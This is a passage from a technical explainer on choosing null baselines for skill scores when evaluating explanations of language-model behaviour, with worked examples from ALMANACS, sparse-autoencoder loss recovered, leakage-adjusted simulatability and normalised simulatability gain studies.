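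The scores can also disagree in the opposite direction. A second simulator predicts 97 of the 100 answers correctly but gives every prediction a probability of 0.999. Its accuracy skill is 1 − 0.03/0.05, or 0.40. Each of its three mistakes adds 6.9 nats to its log loss, and together they exceed the null's loss over all 100 inputs, so its log-loss skill is −0.05. Its Brier skill is 0.37, because a mistake adds at most 1 to the total Brier score, however confident the prediction was.

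Log loss has no such limit, so a simulator that gives a probability of zero to an answer that then occurs has an infinite loss. Researchers can prevent this by capping the probabilities, but the cap affects the score. Limiting the second simulator to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 would raise its log-loss skill from −0.05 to 0.25, so researchers should set the cap before the test and report it with the result. The null can have the same problem if its base rate comes from separate items. If the model answered "yes" to all 20 of those items, the null would predict "yes" with certainty, and a single "no" in the test would make its loss infinite. Adding one to the count of each answer prevents this by giving a base rate of 21/22.

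### McFadden's pseudo-R²

Statisticians know the log-loss skill score as McFadden's pseudo-R², which Daniel McFadden proposed in 1974 for models of choices between discrete options. SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* gives the formula as 1 − ln L / ln L₀, where L is the likelihood of the observed answers under the fitted model and L₀ is their likelihood under a model with only an intercept.

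The best-fitting intercept-only model gives every item the base rate as its probability of "yes". The log-likelihood of n answers is −n times their average log loss, so n cancels and the pseudo-R² formula becomes S_log. In the example, ln L is −15.1, ln L₀ is −19.9 and the pseudo-R² is 0.24. A simulator's score can be negative, although SAS describes the measure as lying between 0 and 1. That range holds for fitted models, as with R² in regression.

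The formula fails when a simulator predicts a continuous quantity with a probability density. Li (2026), in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias*, explains that the log loss of a density can fall below zero, and that changing the units adds a constant to it. Suppose the null predicts an activation with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1, the explanation halves that standard deviation, and each standard deviation matches the spread of the actual errors. Their log losses are 1.42 and 0.73 nats, so the score is 0.49. In units ten times as large, the same predictions have losses of −0.88 and −1.58 nats and a score of −0.78.

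The gap between the two losses is 0.69 nats in either unit. Li's measure therefore uses the gap instead of the ratio. It is 1 − exp(−2 × gap), which is 0.75 here and equals the proportional fall in variance. The problem does not arise when the set of possible answers is fixed.

### When a skill score rewards dishonest predictions

The Brier score and log loss are proper, so a simulator gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to an answer. Absolute error is not proper, because a simulator that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 minimises its expected error by reporting 1.

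Gneiting and Raftery warned that a skill score can be improper even when the score it is built from is proper. The problem comes from the denominator, which is the null's loss. If the null is the base rate of the test answers, its loss depends on those answers, so the same error can lower the skill score more under one outcome than under another.

Take a test of five prompts under the Brier score. The simulator knows that the model will answer "yes" to three and "no" to one, and it believes that "yes" has a probability of 0.5 on the fifth. If the fifth answer is "yes", the base rate is 0.8 and the null's loss is 0.16. If it is "no", the base rate is 0.6 and the null's loss is 0.24. When the simulator reports a probability p for the fifth prompt, its expected skill is

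1 − ½ × ((1 − p)²/5)/0.16 − ½ × (p²/5)/0.24

An honest report of 0.5 gives an expected skill of 0.740, while reporting 0.6 gives the maximum, 0.750. The simulator gains by leaning towards "yes" because its error is divided by the smaller number when the answer is "yes".

*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) describes the remedy. The evaluator takes the base rate, π, from other data and uses its long-run loss, π(1 − π), as the denominator. This denominator does not depend on the test answers, so expected skill rises only when expected loss falls, and an honest report minimises expected loss. With a base rate of 0.7 from earlier data, the denominator is 0.21. The honest report now has an expected skill of 0.762 and the dishonest one 0.752.

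The incentive to misreport remains if the null's prediction is fixed but its loss is not. If the null always predicts 0.7 and the evaluator computes its loss on the five test answers, that loss is 0.17 or 0.25, depending on the answers, and the best report is still about 0.6. A null that always predicts 0.5 does remove the incentive, because its Brier score is 0.25 for any set of answers.

The meteorologist Simon Mason claimed in a 2004 paper that the Brier skill score was proper. Gneiting and Raftery reject this claim, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson. A fixed denominator also has a drawback, because it doesn't adjust for how hard the test items happened to be.

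For most evaluations the ordinary version is good enough. In a test of 100 prompts with 79 known "yes" answers, 20 known "no" answers and one toss-up, the report with the highest expected skill for the toss-up is 0.51, close to the honest 0.5. On any single test set, all simulators are compared with the same null, so ranking them by skill gives the same order as ranking them by raw loss. The incentive to misreport matters more when someone trains or selects simulators on skill averaged over many small tests. Training on the proper loss and using the skill score only to report results avoids the problem. According to *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, propriety matters even when no forecaster is trying to exploit the score, because only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently.

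### Predicting probabilities

An evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities can score predictions of those probabilities instead of predictions of its answers. If the true probability is y, the expected log loss of a prediction p is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its minimum, at p = y, is the entropy H(y) rather than zero. Subtracting this minimum leaves the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, and the general formula becomes 1 minus the explanation's average divergence divided by the null's.

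Behaviour A has true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The simulator predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives an average log loss of 0.500. The null, which always predicts 0.5, has a loss of 0.693, and the floor is 0.468. The skill is therefore (0.693 − 0.500) / (0.693 − 0.468), or 0.86. Behaviour B has a skill of 0.19. These skills are close to the behaviours' FVEs of 0.90 and 0.20. Ignoring the floor would cut A's skill to 0.28, because the simulator would then need to know which answer the model would draw at random to get a perfect score.

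### ALMANACS

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, used this divergence to test whether explanations help predict a language model's behaviour on new inputs. Their benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, including sycophancy, hiring decisions and power seeking. The behaviour to be predicted is the model's probability of answering "yes". They studied two small open models, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion).

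Each topic has 15 templates, each a short scenario with five blanks. Filling the blanks in different ways produced 500 training questions and 50 test questions per template. Some phrases in the test questions never appear in the training questions, so a simulator cannot rely entirely on matching cases it has seen. The questions have no objectively right answer, so an explanation cannot help the simulator by teaching it to answer correctly. With calculus questions, an "explanation" that only taught calculus would help the simulator predict a competent model, even if it contained nothing about that model.

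The simulator was GPT-4. For each test question it saw the ten most similar training questions from the same template, with the model's probability of "yes" and an explanation for each. It did not see an explanation of the test question, which might have given the answer away. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation:

- A counterfactual is a similar question on which the model's probability differed by more than 0.2.
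- A rationalisation is the model's own step-by-step account of its answer.
- An attention explanation lists the 25 words or word fragments to which the model's last layer attended most.
- An integrated-gradients explanation is a similar list, chosen by a method that traces the output back to the input through the model's gradients.

They compared these with four naive predictors. One always predicts the training average, one copies the nearest training question, one averages the nearest three, and one is a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question's text. They also ran a control in which GPT-4 saw the same ten questions and probabilities without the explanations. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG), a later score for models' self-explanations, also uses the simulator's unaided predictions as its baseline.

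| Predictor | Divergence, Flan-Alpaca | Divergence, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with rationalisations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
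| GPT-4 with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

These losses give very different skill scores depending on the null. Against the training average, the four methods score between 0.33 and 0.53 across the two models, which would look like solid evidence that the explanations work. Against logistic regression they score between −0.11 and 0.18, and against the control between −0.25 and 0.10. The only positive score against the control, 0.10, is for counterfactuals on Flan-Alpaca, and it could be anything from 0 to 0.19 because the published losses have only two decimals. Mills and colleagues concluded that no method reliably improved on the control.

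These figures understate the strength of logistic regression. The researchers generated several hundred templates for most topics and kept the 15 on which logistic regression predicted worst, to make the benchmark hard. It was still the best of the naive predictors. Copying the nearest neighbour did worse on Flan-Alpaca than ignoring the question, so a null that uses the input is not always harder to beat than a constant.

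Results on single topics varied more than the averages. Counterfactuals lowered the divergence on Flan-Alpaca's sycophancy questions from 0.19 to 0.15, a skill of 0.21 over the control. Rationalisations raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 on Vicuna's questions about situational awareness, a skill of −1.25. The average absolute error on those questions was 0.12 with or without rationalisations. This suggests that the rationalisations led GPT-4 to make a few very confident mistakes, which the divergence penalises far more heavily than absolute error does.

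Explanations might also have failed because GPT-4 could not use them. To test this, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula that gave each of the five blanks a weight, and wrote explanations that they knew to be informative. GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of the formula and 0.16 with the actual weights, so it could use a good explanation. Ten human participants, who worked a total of 400 hours on a sample of the language-model questions, gave the same overall result as GPT-4, with no method clearly better than the control. Explanations did help the participants on a few sets of questions where they had not helped GPT-4, such as the hiring questions.

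In the test with the formula, GPT-4 without explanations was the weakest of the three baselines, whereas on the real models it had been the strongest. Its divergence was higher than that of the training average (0.41) and logistic regression (0.35). The vague description scored 0.44 against GPT-4 without explanations and 0.14 against logistic regression.

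## Choosing the null predictor

The explanations in ALMANACS looked useful when the baseline was the training average, but not when it was GPT-4 without explanations. Both results are correct, but only the second shows whether reading the explanations helped.

### Five nulls and what beating them shows

| Null | What it predicts | What an explanation shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | A value chosen in advance, such as 0.5 | The predictions are better than those of someone who knows nothing about the model |
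| Fitted mean | The behaviour's average or base rate | The predictions separate some inputs from others |
| Group mean | The average for the item's topic, template or other group | The predictions also separate items within a group |
| Random or shuffled explanation | Whatever follows from noise, or from another behaviour's explanation | The content of this particular explanation matters |
| Unaided simulator | Whatever the simulator predicts from the input alone | The explanation adds something the simulator could not work out for itself |

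The nulls run roughly from weakest to strongest. A fixed guess needs no data, a fitted mean needs a record of the model's past behaviour, and a group mean also needs a way to sort the items into groups. A random explanation is noise in the format of an explanation, such as a heat map with arbitrary values. A shuffled explanation is a real one that belongs to another feature or behaviour. It has the usual style and length, so it controls for the effect of giving the simulator something plausible to read. The unaided simulator, which gets no explanation, is usually harder to beat because a wrong explanation can make a simulator's predictions worse.

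Which null predictor is stronger can change from one test to another. In the ALMANACS test with a simple formula, the unaided simulator was a weaker null than the training average.

The right null depends on the claim. A simulator with no description of a feature has little basis for predicting when the feature activates, so the feature's mean activation is often a reasonable null for explanations of features. But a language model predicting another model's answers can work out a lot from the question, so a claim that explanations help it must be tested against the same model's predictions without them.

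### How a change of null changes the score

Suppose the best possible loss is zero and an explanation's loss is L. Its score is S₁ = 1 − L/L₁ against a null with loss L₁, and S₂ = 1 − L/L₂ against a null with loss L₂. Since L is the same in both cases,

(1 − S₁)·L₁ = L = (1 − S₂)·L₂

and dividing by L₂ gives

1 − S₂ = (1 − S₁)·L₁/L₂

1 − S is the share of the null's error that remains after reading the explanation. Changing the null multiplies this share by the old null's loss divided by the new null's loss. If the new null has a tenth of the old one's loss, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.50, a score of 0.90 becomes 0, and a score of 0.80 becomes −1. When the best loss is above zero, the same rule holds after subtracting it from both nulls' losses, L₁ and L₂.

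The ratio L₁/L₂ is the same positive number for all explanations of one behaviour tested on the same items, so the explanation with the smallest remaining error scores highest whichever null the researcher uses. The ratio differs between behaviours, so changing the null can reverse their order.

Behaviours A and B from the running example show such a reversal. With the mean as the null, A's explanation scored 0.90 and B's scored 0.20. If the null always predicts 0.5 instead, A's score stays at 0.90 because A's mean is already 0.5. For B, always predicting 0.5 has a loss of 0.203, compared with 0.0005 for the mean. B's remaining share of error is therefore multiplied by 0.0005/0.203, or about 0.0025, which reduces it from 0.80 to 0.002 and raises B's score from 0.20 to 0.998.

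B's explanation now looks better than A's, although neither explanation has changed. Almost all of B's new score comes from knowing that the model rarely answers "yes". Always predicting B's mean of 0.05 would score 0.9975 against the guess of 0.5. Even the poor explanation of B, which led the simulator to predict 0.10 for every prompt, rises from −5 to 0.985. That is still below the better explanation's 0.998, as the identity requires, but above A's 0.90.

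The other nulls need a few more assumptions:

- For the group mean, prompts 1 and 2 concern one topic, and prompts 3 and 4 another.
- For the shuffled explanation, the simulator reads the two explanations the wrong way round and makes for each behaviour the predictions it had made for the other.
- Without an explanation, the simulator predicts 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 for A, and 0.10 throughout for B.

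| Null | Null's loss, A | Skill, A | Null's loss, B | Skill, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.203 | 0.998 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| Group mean | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | −3 |
| Shuffled explanation | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.999 |
| Unaided simulator | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.87 |

A's explanation scores zero against the group mean because the simulator's predictions, 0.2 and 0.8, equal the averages of the two topics. The explanation may have contained only the information that the model tends to answer "yes" on one topic and "no" on the other. As with the overall mean, a real test would compute the group means on separate items.

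The shuffled explanation is the easiest null to beat here. A's probabilities average 0.5 and B's average 0.05, so swapping the explanations puts every prediction at the wrong level. Both explanations get nearly the maximum score just for predicting the right level. Taking the shuffled explanation from a behaviour with a similar average would make the control stricter.

B scores higher than A against the unaided simulator because its explanation corrected the simulator's guess from 0.10 to about 0.05. This correction is useful only to someone who did not already know B's average. If researchers publish each null's loss along with the scores, readers can convert scores from one null to another.

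Skill scores are guaranteed to rank explanations in the same order as raw loss only if every explanation is compared with the same null loss. Suppose one explanation reduces a strong simulator's loss from a null loss of 0.04 to 0.02, and another reduces a weak simulator's loss from a null loss of 0.10 to 0.03. The skill scores are 0.50 and 0.70, so the explanation with the higher raw loss gets the higher score.

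### A random explanation as the null

The climate study *Finding the right XAI method* used a random explanation as its null. Philine Bommer and colleagues trained two small neural networks to identify the decade from a map of one year's temperatures. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080. One network got about 67% of the test maps right, and the other, a convolutional network, about 71%.

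The researchers then applied up to ten attribution methods to each network. An attribution method produces a second map, which shows how much each point on the temperature map mattered to the network's answer. They rated these maps on five properties, with two metrics for each:

- Robustness means that the map changes little when the input changes slightly.
- Faithfulness means that altering the points marked as important changes the network's answer.
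- Complexity is good when a few points carry most of the importance.
- Localisation means that the important points fall in a region chosen beforehand, in this case the North Atlantic.
- Randomisation means that the map changes when the researchers perturb the network's weights or explain a different decade.

The metrics have different scales, and a perfect result is 0 on some and 1 on others. The researchers therefore converted each result q into a skill score,

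S = (q − q_r) / (q* − q_r)

where q* is the perfect result and q_r is the result of a random map. Every point on the random map has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For most metrics, the researchers drew a new map each time the calculation called for an explanation. These are the scores for the simpler network, averaged over 50 explanations per method:

| Property | Skill against the random map |
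|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Up to about 0.6, but negative for some methods on one metric |
| Complexity | Low on one metric, up to 0.47 on the other |
| Localisation | Low, at most 0.33 in the comparison of the two networks |
| Randomisation | 0.10 to 0.58 for a different decade, 0.58 to 0.99 for perturbed weights |

The high robustness scores are largely due to the choice of null. Each random map is unrelated to the previous one, so most methods that compute a map from the input will be more stable than the null. A map that was the same for every input would get a perfect robustness score of 1 while explaining nothing.

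The null is designed to violate each property as badly as possible, so a score of zero marks a worst case rather than a plausible alternative. For randomisation, the random map must stay fixed because the test is meant to detect maps that do not respond to changes in the network. A fixed map correlates perfectly with itself, so q_r equals 1 and the skill score is 1 minus the correlation.

A method that scores 0.9 on robustness and 0.3 on localisation is therefore not necessarily three times as good at the first as at the second. Comparing methods on a single metric is safer, since all are scored against the same kind of null. The most faithful maps came from methods that multiply the network's sensitivity at each point by the input value there, or do something similar. Methods that show sensitivity alone scored below zero on one faithfulness metric, so they did worse than noise. The researchers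 explain that these maps show how the output would respond to a change at each point, whereas the metric tests how much each point contributed.

### A reference level that matches no forecast

Some fields replace the null with a conventional pass mark. Meteorologists do this with the fractions skill score (FSS), which they use for forecasts on a grid, such as rainfall maps. A square-by-square comparison penalises a forecast twice for putting a storm slightly in the wrong place, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain it wrongly predicted. The FSS instead compares the share of wet squares in a window around each point:

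FSS = 1 − (average of (f − x)²) / (average of (f² + x²))

Here f is the forecast share and x is the observed share. Forecasters repeat the calculation with wider and wider windows. By convention, they call a forecast useful at a given width if its FSS exceeds (1 + π)/2, where π is the share of all squares that were wet.

Antonio and Aitchison (2025), in *How to Derive Skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, argue that this level has no clear meaning, because its derivation mixes two different forecasts. The numerator uses a forecast of π at every square, which has an average squared error of π(1 − π). The denominator uses a random yes-or-no forecast and equals 2π. The level is therefore 1 − (1 − π)/2, or (1 + π)/2, which is 0.55 if a tenth of the squares are wet. Using the same forecast in both places gives a much lower level at the scale of single squares, 0.18 for the constant forecast and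 0.10 for the random one.

The pass mark also stays the same as the window widens, although wide windows are easier to predict. Antonio and Aitchison replace it with the score of a random forecast in which each square is wet with probability π, independently of the others:

FSS_random = 2π² / (2π² + π(1 − π)/w² + s²)

The window is w squares wide, and s² is the variance of the observed shares. Both variance terms tend to shrink as the window grows, so the random forecast's score rises. If a tenth of the squares are wet, the window is 21 squares wide and s² is 0.002, the random forecast scores 0.90. A real forecast could then pass the 0.55 mark while scoring far below the random one.

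They compared the two standards on forecasts of six-hour rainfall over equatorial East Africa in 2019.

| Date | Skill according to the usual level | Skill against the random forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Only above about 100 km | At every width |
| 15 March | From about 2,500 km | Only below about 200 km |
| 31 May | From about 1,500 km | At no width |

On 15 March, the forecast reached the usual level at a width where its shares had a strong negative correlation with the observed ones. The forecast put the most rain in one part of the region, but the satellites recorded the most rain in another. On 1 March, the forecast was better than chance at small scales but fell below the usual level. Antonio and Aitchison picked these dates to illustrate striking behaviour, so the examples do not show how often the conclusion changes. They recommend comparing forecasts with their random reference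 or another simple baseline, such as climatology or persistence (the assumption that current conditions will continue).

A pass mark for explanations, such as a correlation above 0.5, has the same weakness unless someone has worked out what a real null predictor would score on the same items.

### Deleting the activation

Research on sparse autoencoders provides an example of a null that is too weak. An autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation is not exact, so researchers check how much its errors matter to the language model. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which runs the model three times on the same text. The first run uses the original activation, the second puts the reconstruction in its place, and the third puts zeros in its place. Each run gives an average log loss for predicting the next token, and the result is

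loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

This is the general skill score, with the reconstruction as the explanation. The null predictor is the model with its activation deleted, and the best loss is the intact model's loss.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) explains why setting the residual stream to zero gives a null that is too easy to beat. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, so zeroing it wipes out what the earlier layers have computed. The model's loss becomes very high, and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference between that loss and the original model's.

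Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million features and reconstructed activations from GPT-4. Although it recovered 98.2% of the loss, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Gao and colleagues considered this comparison a more natural measure than the percentage of loss recovered. But it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for similar models, which few researchers outside the large laboratories can find out for a leading model.

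Both results can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00 nats, deleting the activation raises the loss to 12.00, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction gives 2.18. The loss recovered is (12.00 − 2.18)/(12.00 − 2.00), or 98.2%. If the null were instead a smaller language model with a loss of 2.30, the same reconstruction would score (2.30 − 2.18)/(2.30 − 2.00), or 40%.

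Researchers still use loss recovered, but they now often report other measures with it. Gao and colleagues divided the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. *ProtSAE* (2025), a study of language models for proteins, reports both loss recovered and this normalised error, so its evaluation contains two nulls. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, kept loss recovered, with deletion as the null, as one of eight metrics. They regard the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still sets the zero of its scores by deleting the activation, for both log loss and the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions.

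The additional metrics can change which autoencoder looks best. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse than other types on the traditional measures but were much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that autoencoders trained end to end scored similarly to others on log loss but notably worse on several other SAEBench metrics.

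A stronger null can also expose weaknesses that the usual ones hide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) builds baselines by keeping an important part of the autoencoder at or near random values and training the rest as usual. In some baselines, the feature directions are random and either fixed or allowed to move only a little during training. In another, the weights that determine when each feature activates are random. If the standard measures reflect what an autoencoder has learned about the model's features, a fully trained autoencoder should beat these baselines easily.

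The last column of this table treats the baseline as the null and 1 as the best possible result.

| Measure | Partly random baseline | Fully trained | Skill against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Finding known concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

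Fraction of variance explained (FVE) uses the mean as its null predictor, and replacing the mean with the partly random autoencoder cuts the score from 0.85 to 0.29. The baselines still learn a good deal from the data, so they are much stronger than pure noise. The low scores mean that the standard measures depend only weakly on whether the feature directions or activation patterns were learned, not that trained autoencoders reconstruct activations badly.

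Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check which ones the autoencoders found. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. An FVE of 0.71 against the mean is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

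### Explanations that give away the answer

Even the unaided simulator is not a sufficient control when the explanation contains the answer. In one test, a model had to choose what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to: passing out, death or exhaustion. The explanation described someone running too hard as "likely to be exhausted". A simulator can pick the right answer from that sentence without learning anything about how the model decides.

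Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure, LAS, that controls for this. Their simulator is T5, a small language model they trained to predict another model's answers. During training they randomly withheld either the question or the explanation, so the simulator could work from either one alone. For each test item, it then predicts the answer from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone.

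If the simulator predicts correctly from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Sort the items into a leaking group and a non-leaking group.
2. In each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both.
3. Take the plain average of the two differences, whatever the sizes of the groups.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. On those items, the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. On the other ten, it lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%. The overall gain of 17 percentage points comes from the leaking items, but LAS averages the two groups equally, so it is (20 − 10)/2, or 5 points.

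Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four models on two datasets. This table gives the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions like the one about marathon runners. Some models wrote the explanation from the question alone, while others wrote it to support a given answer. In the two-stage models, a classifier read the explanations before choosing an answer.

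| Source of explanations | Simulator's accuracy with question and explanation | LAS, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One model, from the question alone | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| One model, to support its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Two stages, from the question alone | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Two stages, to support each possible answer | 88.5% | 10.3 |

The explanations with the highest simulator accuracy have a negative LAS, although the 95% confidence interval, about four points either way, includes zero. Human explanations led to slightly lower accuracy but have the highest LAS. A change of null preserves the order of explanations that share a null, but these explanations do not, because each model gives its own answers and some are easier to guess from the question. LAS also reweights the items according to leakage.

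LAS is an unnormalised difference in accuracy, so it is not yet a skill score. A simulator that is right 95% of the time without explanations can gain at most 5 percentage points, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain 40. Hase and colleagues warn that scores from different datasets are not directly comparable for this reason. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) divides the gain in accuracy by the unaided simulator's error rate but, unlike LAS, does not group items by leakage.

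Giving both groups equal weight also makes LAS noisy when nearly all the explanations leak. By the simulator's estimate, about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA leaked, so the 150 or so that didn't, out of roughly 1,000 test items, determined half the score. The definition of leakage is imperfect too, because it includes lucky guesses. With three choices, a simulator that learned nothing from an explanation would still be right about a third of the time.

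To check the automatic version, three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 items. They judged that 428 of the explanations leaked, and T5 missed 87 of those. The rank correlation between their leakage labels and T5's was 0.53. The correlation was only 0.29 for the explanation's effect on single items, so the automatic score is a rough guide to what a human reader would gain.

Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation will often mention the answer. In their study, crowd workers' ratings of explanations had little relation to LAS and rose most clearly with how well the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. Asking people to rate explanations may therefore reward leakage, which LAS controls for.

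Later studies, including ALMANACS and Mayne et al., reduce leakage by explaining one case and testing the simulator on another, where repeating the original answer may be wrong.

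## How two nulls gave different rankings of model self-explanations

Researchers who use an unaided simulator as the null must still decide whether to show it only the new question or also the model's answer to a similar one. Mayne and colleagues tried both in their study of models that explain their own answers. In one family of models, switching nulls moved the smallest model from last place to first.

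### Testing explanations on a second case

The study covers 18 language models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered two-choice questions from seven datasets and explained its choices. Six of the datasets are tables about people, and the researchers turned the rows into short descriptions. A model might have to say whether an employee will leave soon or whether a patient has diabetes. In the seventh, Moral Machines, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must say which of two fatal outcomes is better.

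The researchers paired each question with a similar one, which they call a counterfactual. They took 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets. In the six tables, the counterfactual is another row that differs in at most two attributes. Earlier studies edited the inputs instead, which can produce impossible cases, such as a breast-cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

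Counterfactuals that differ too much from the original question are also a problem, because they test knowledge that the explanation wasn't meant to provide. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict what the model will say about a pea and a dollar bill, a simulator also needs to know how heavy the model thinks a dollar bill is.

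Five language models acted as simulators. Each predicted the model's answer to the counterfactual twice. The first time, it saw the original question, the model's answer to it and the counterfactual. The second time, it also saw the model's explanation. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) compares the two accuracies:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

The NSG is the general skill score with 0–1 error as the loss, the unaided simulator as the null and a best loss of zero. Suppose a simulator makes 30 errors in 100 predictions without explanations. If the explanations correct 12 of those errors and cause 3 new ones, the NSG is 9/30, or 30%. A model that answers the same question inconsistently cannot reach 100%.

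### How normalising changes the order

On average, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. This table shows seven of the models. In the Qwen and Gemma names, the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain, points | NSG |
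|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 3.78 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.25% | 76.69% | 7.44 | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.89% | 82.08% | 9.19 | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 10.82 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.48% | 79.49% | 10.02 | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.63% | 82.44% | 7.81 | 30.8% |

Qwen 3 4B has a slightly larger gain than Claude Opus 4.5 but a lower NSG. Without explanations, the simulators were right about Opus 74.00% of the time, leaving 26.00 points of error to remove, compared with 30.75 for Qwen. Dividing each gain by the remaining error gives an NSG of 28.4% for Opus (7.38/26.00) and 24.2% for Qwen (7.44/30.75).

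The original difference of 0.06 points was far too small to be meaningful, so Opus and Qwen were effectively tied before normalising put Opus ahead. That lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (25.6% to 30.8% for Opus and 21.8% to 26.3% for Qwen). GPT-5 nano and Qwen 3 14B also swap ranks, by similarly small margins.

Accuracy with explanations gives a different ranking again. Gemini 3 Flash ranks first of the 18 models on accuracy, but twelfth on gain and tenth on NSG. Its answers were the easiest to predict without any explanation. The rankings can differ because each model has its own null loss.

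### Where explanations made predictions worse

The average NSG per dataset ranged from 6.0% on Moral Machines to 42.8% on the diabetes questions. On Moral Machines, explanations from the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models made the simulators significantly less accurate. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% there (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%), which means its explanations increased the simulators' errors by almost a third. Over all seven datasets, the same model had an NSG of 33.7%.

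GPT-5.2 provides an example of how an explanation can mislead. It had to choose between letting a car hit a barrier, which would kill the four men inside, and swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose the barrier and explained that a car should not be steered into pedestrians. All five simulators predicted that it would choose the barrier again if the women were in the car and the men were crossing, but it chose to swerve.

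Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models they list. They calculate this rate without a null, so it includes cases that all five simulators would also have got wrong without the explanation. It therefore probably overstates how often the explanations caused the wrong predictions.

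### Hiding the model's original answer

In the main test, the unaided simulator can learn something about the model from its answer to the original question. Mayne and colleagues removed this advantage in a second test by showing the unaided simulator only the counterfactual. They ran this no-information null on the six Qwen 3 models with three of the simulators.

All six models still had positive scores, but their order changed. In the main test, NSG rose steadily with size in this family, from 11.0% for the 0.6B model to 35.6% for the 32B. Against the no-information null, the 0.6B model had the largest gain, both in percentage points and after normalising.

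The researchers attribute this to the 0.6B model choosing the same option almost every time, whatever the question. A simulator that sees only the counterfactual lacks this information, so its predictions are often wrong. One of the model's earlier answers is a strong clue, even without an explanation. Because the simulator receives the original answer along with the explanation, the score against the no-information null also credits the explanation with any improvement that comes from the answer.

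Two invented models show how large this effect can be. Model M answers "yes" to 95% of questions regardless of their content. Model N answers "yes" to 55%, and its answers depend on the question. Simulators that have read the explanations predict M's answers correctly 91% of the time and N's 82% of the time.

| Null | Null's accuracy, M | Skill, M | Null's accuracy, N | Skill, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
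| Simulator sees only the new question | 50% | 0.82 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Simulator also sees the original question and answer | 90% | 0.10 | 74% | 0.31 |
| Always guess "yes" | 95% | −0.80 | 55% | 0.60 |

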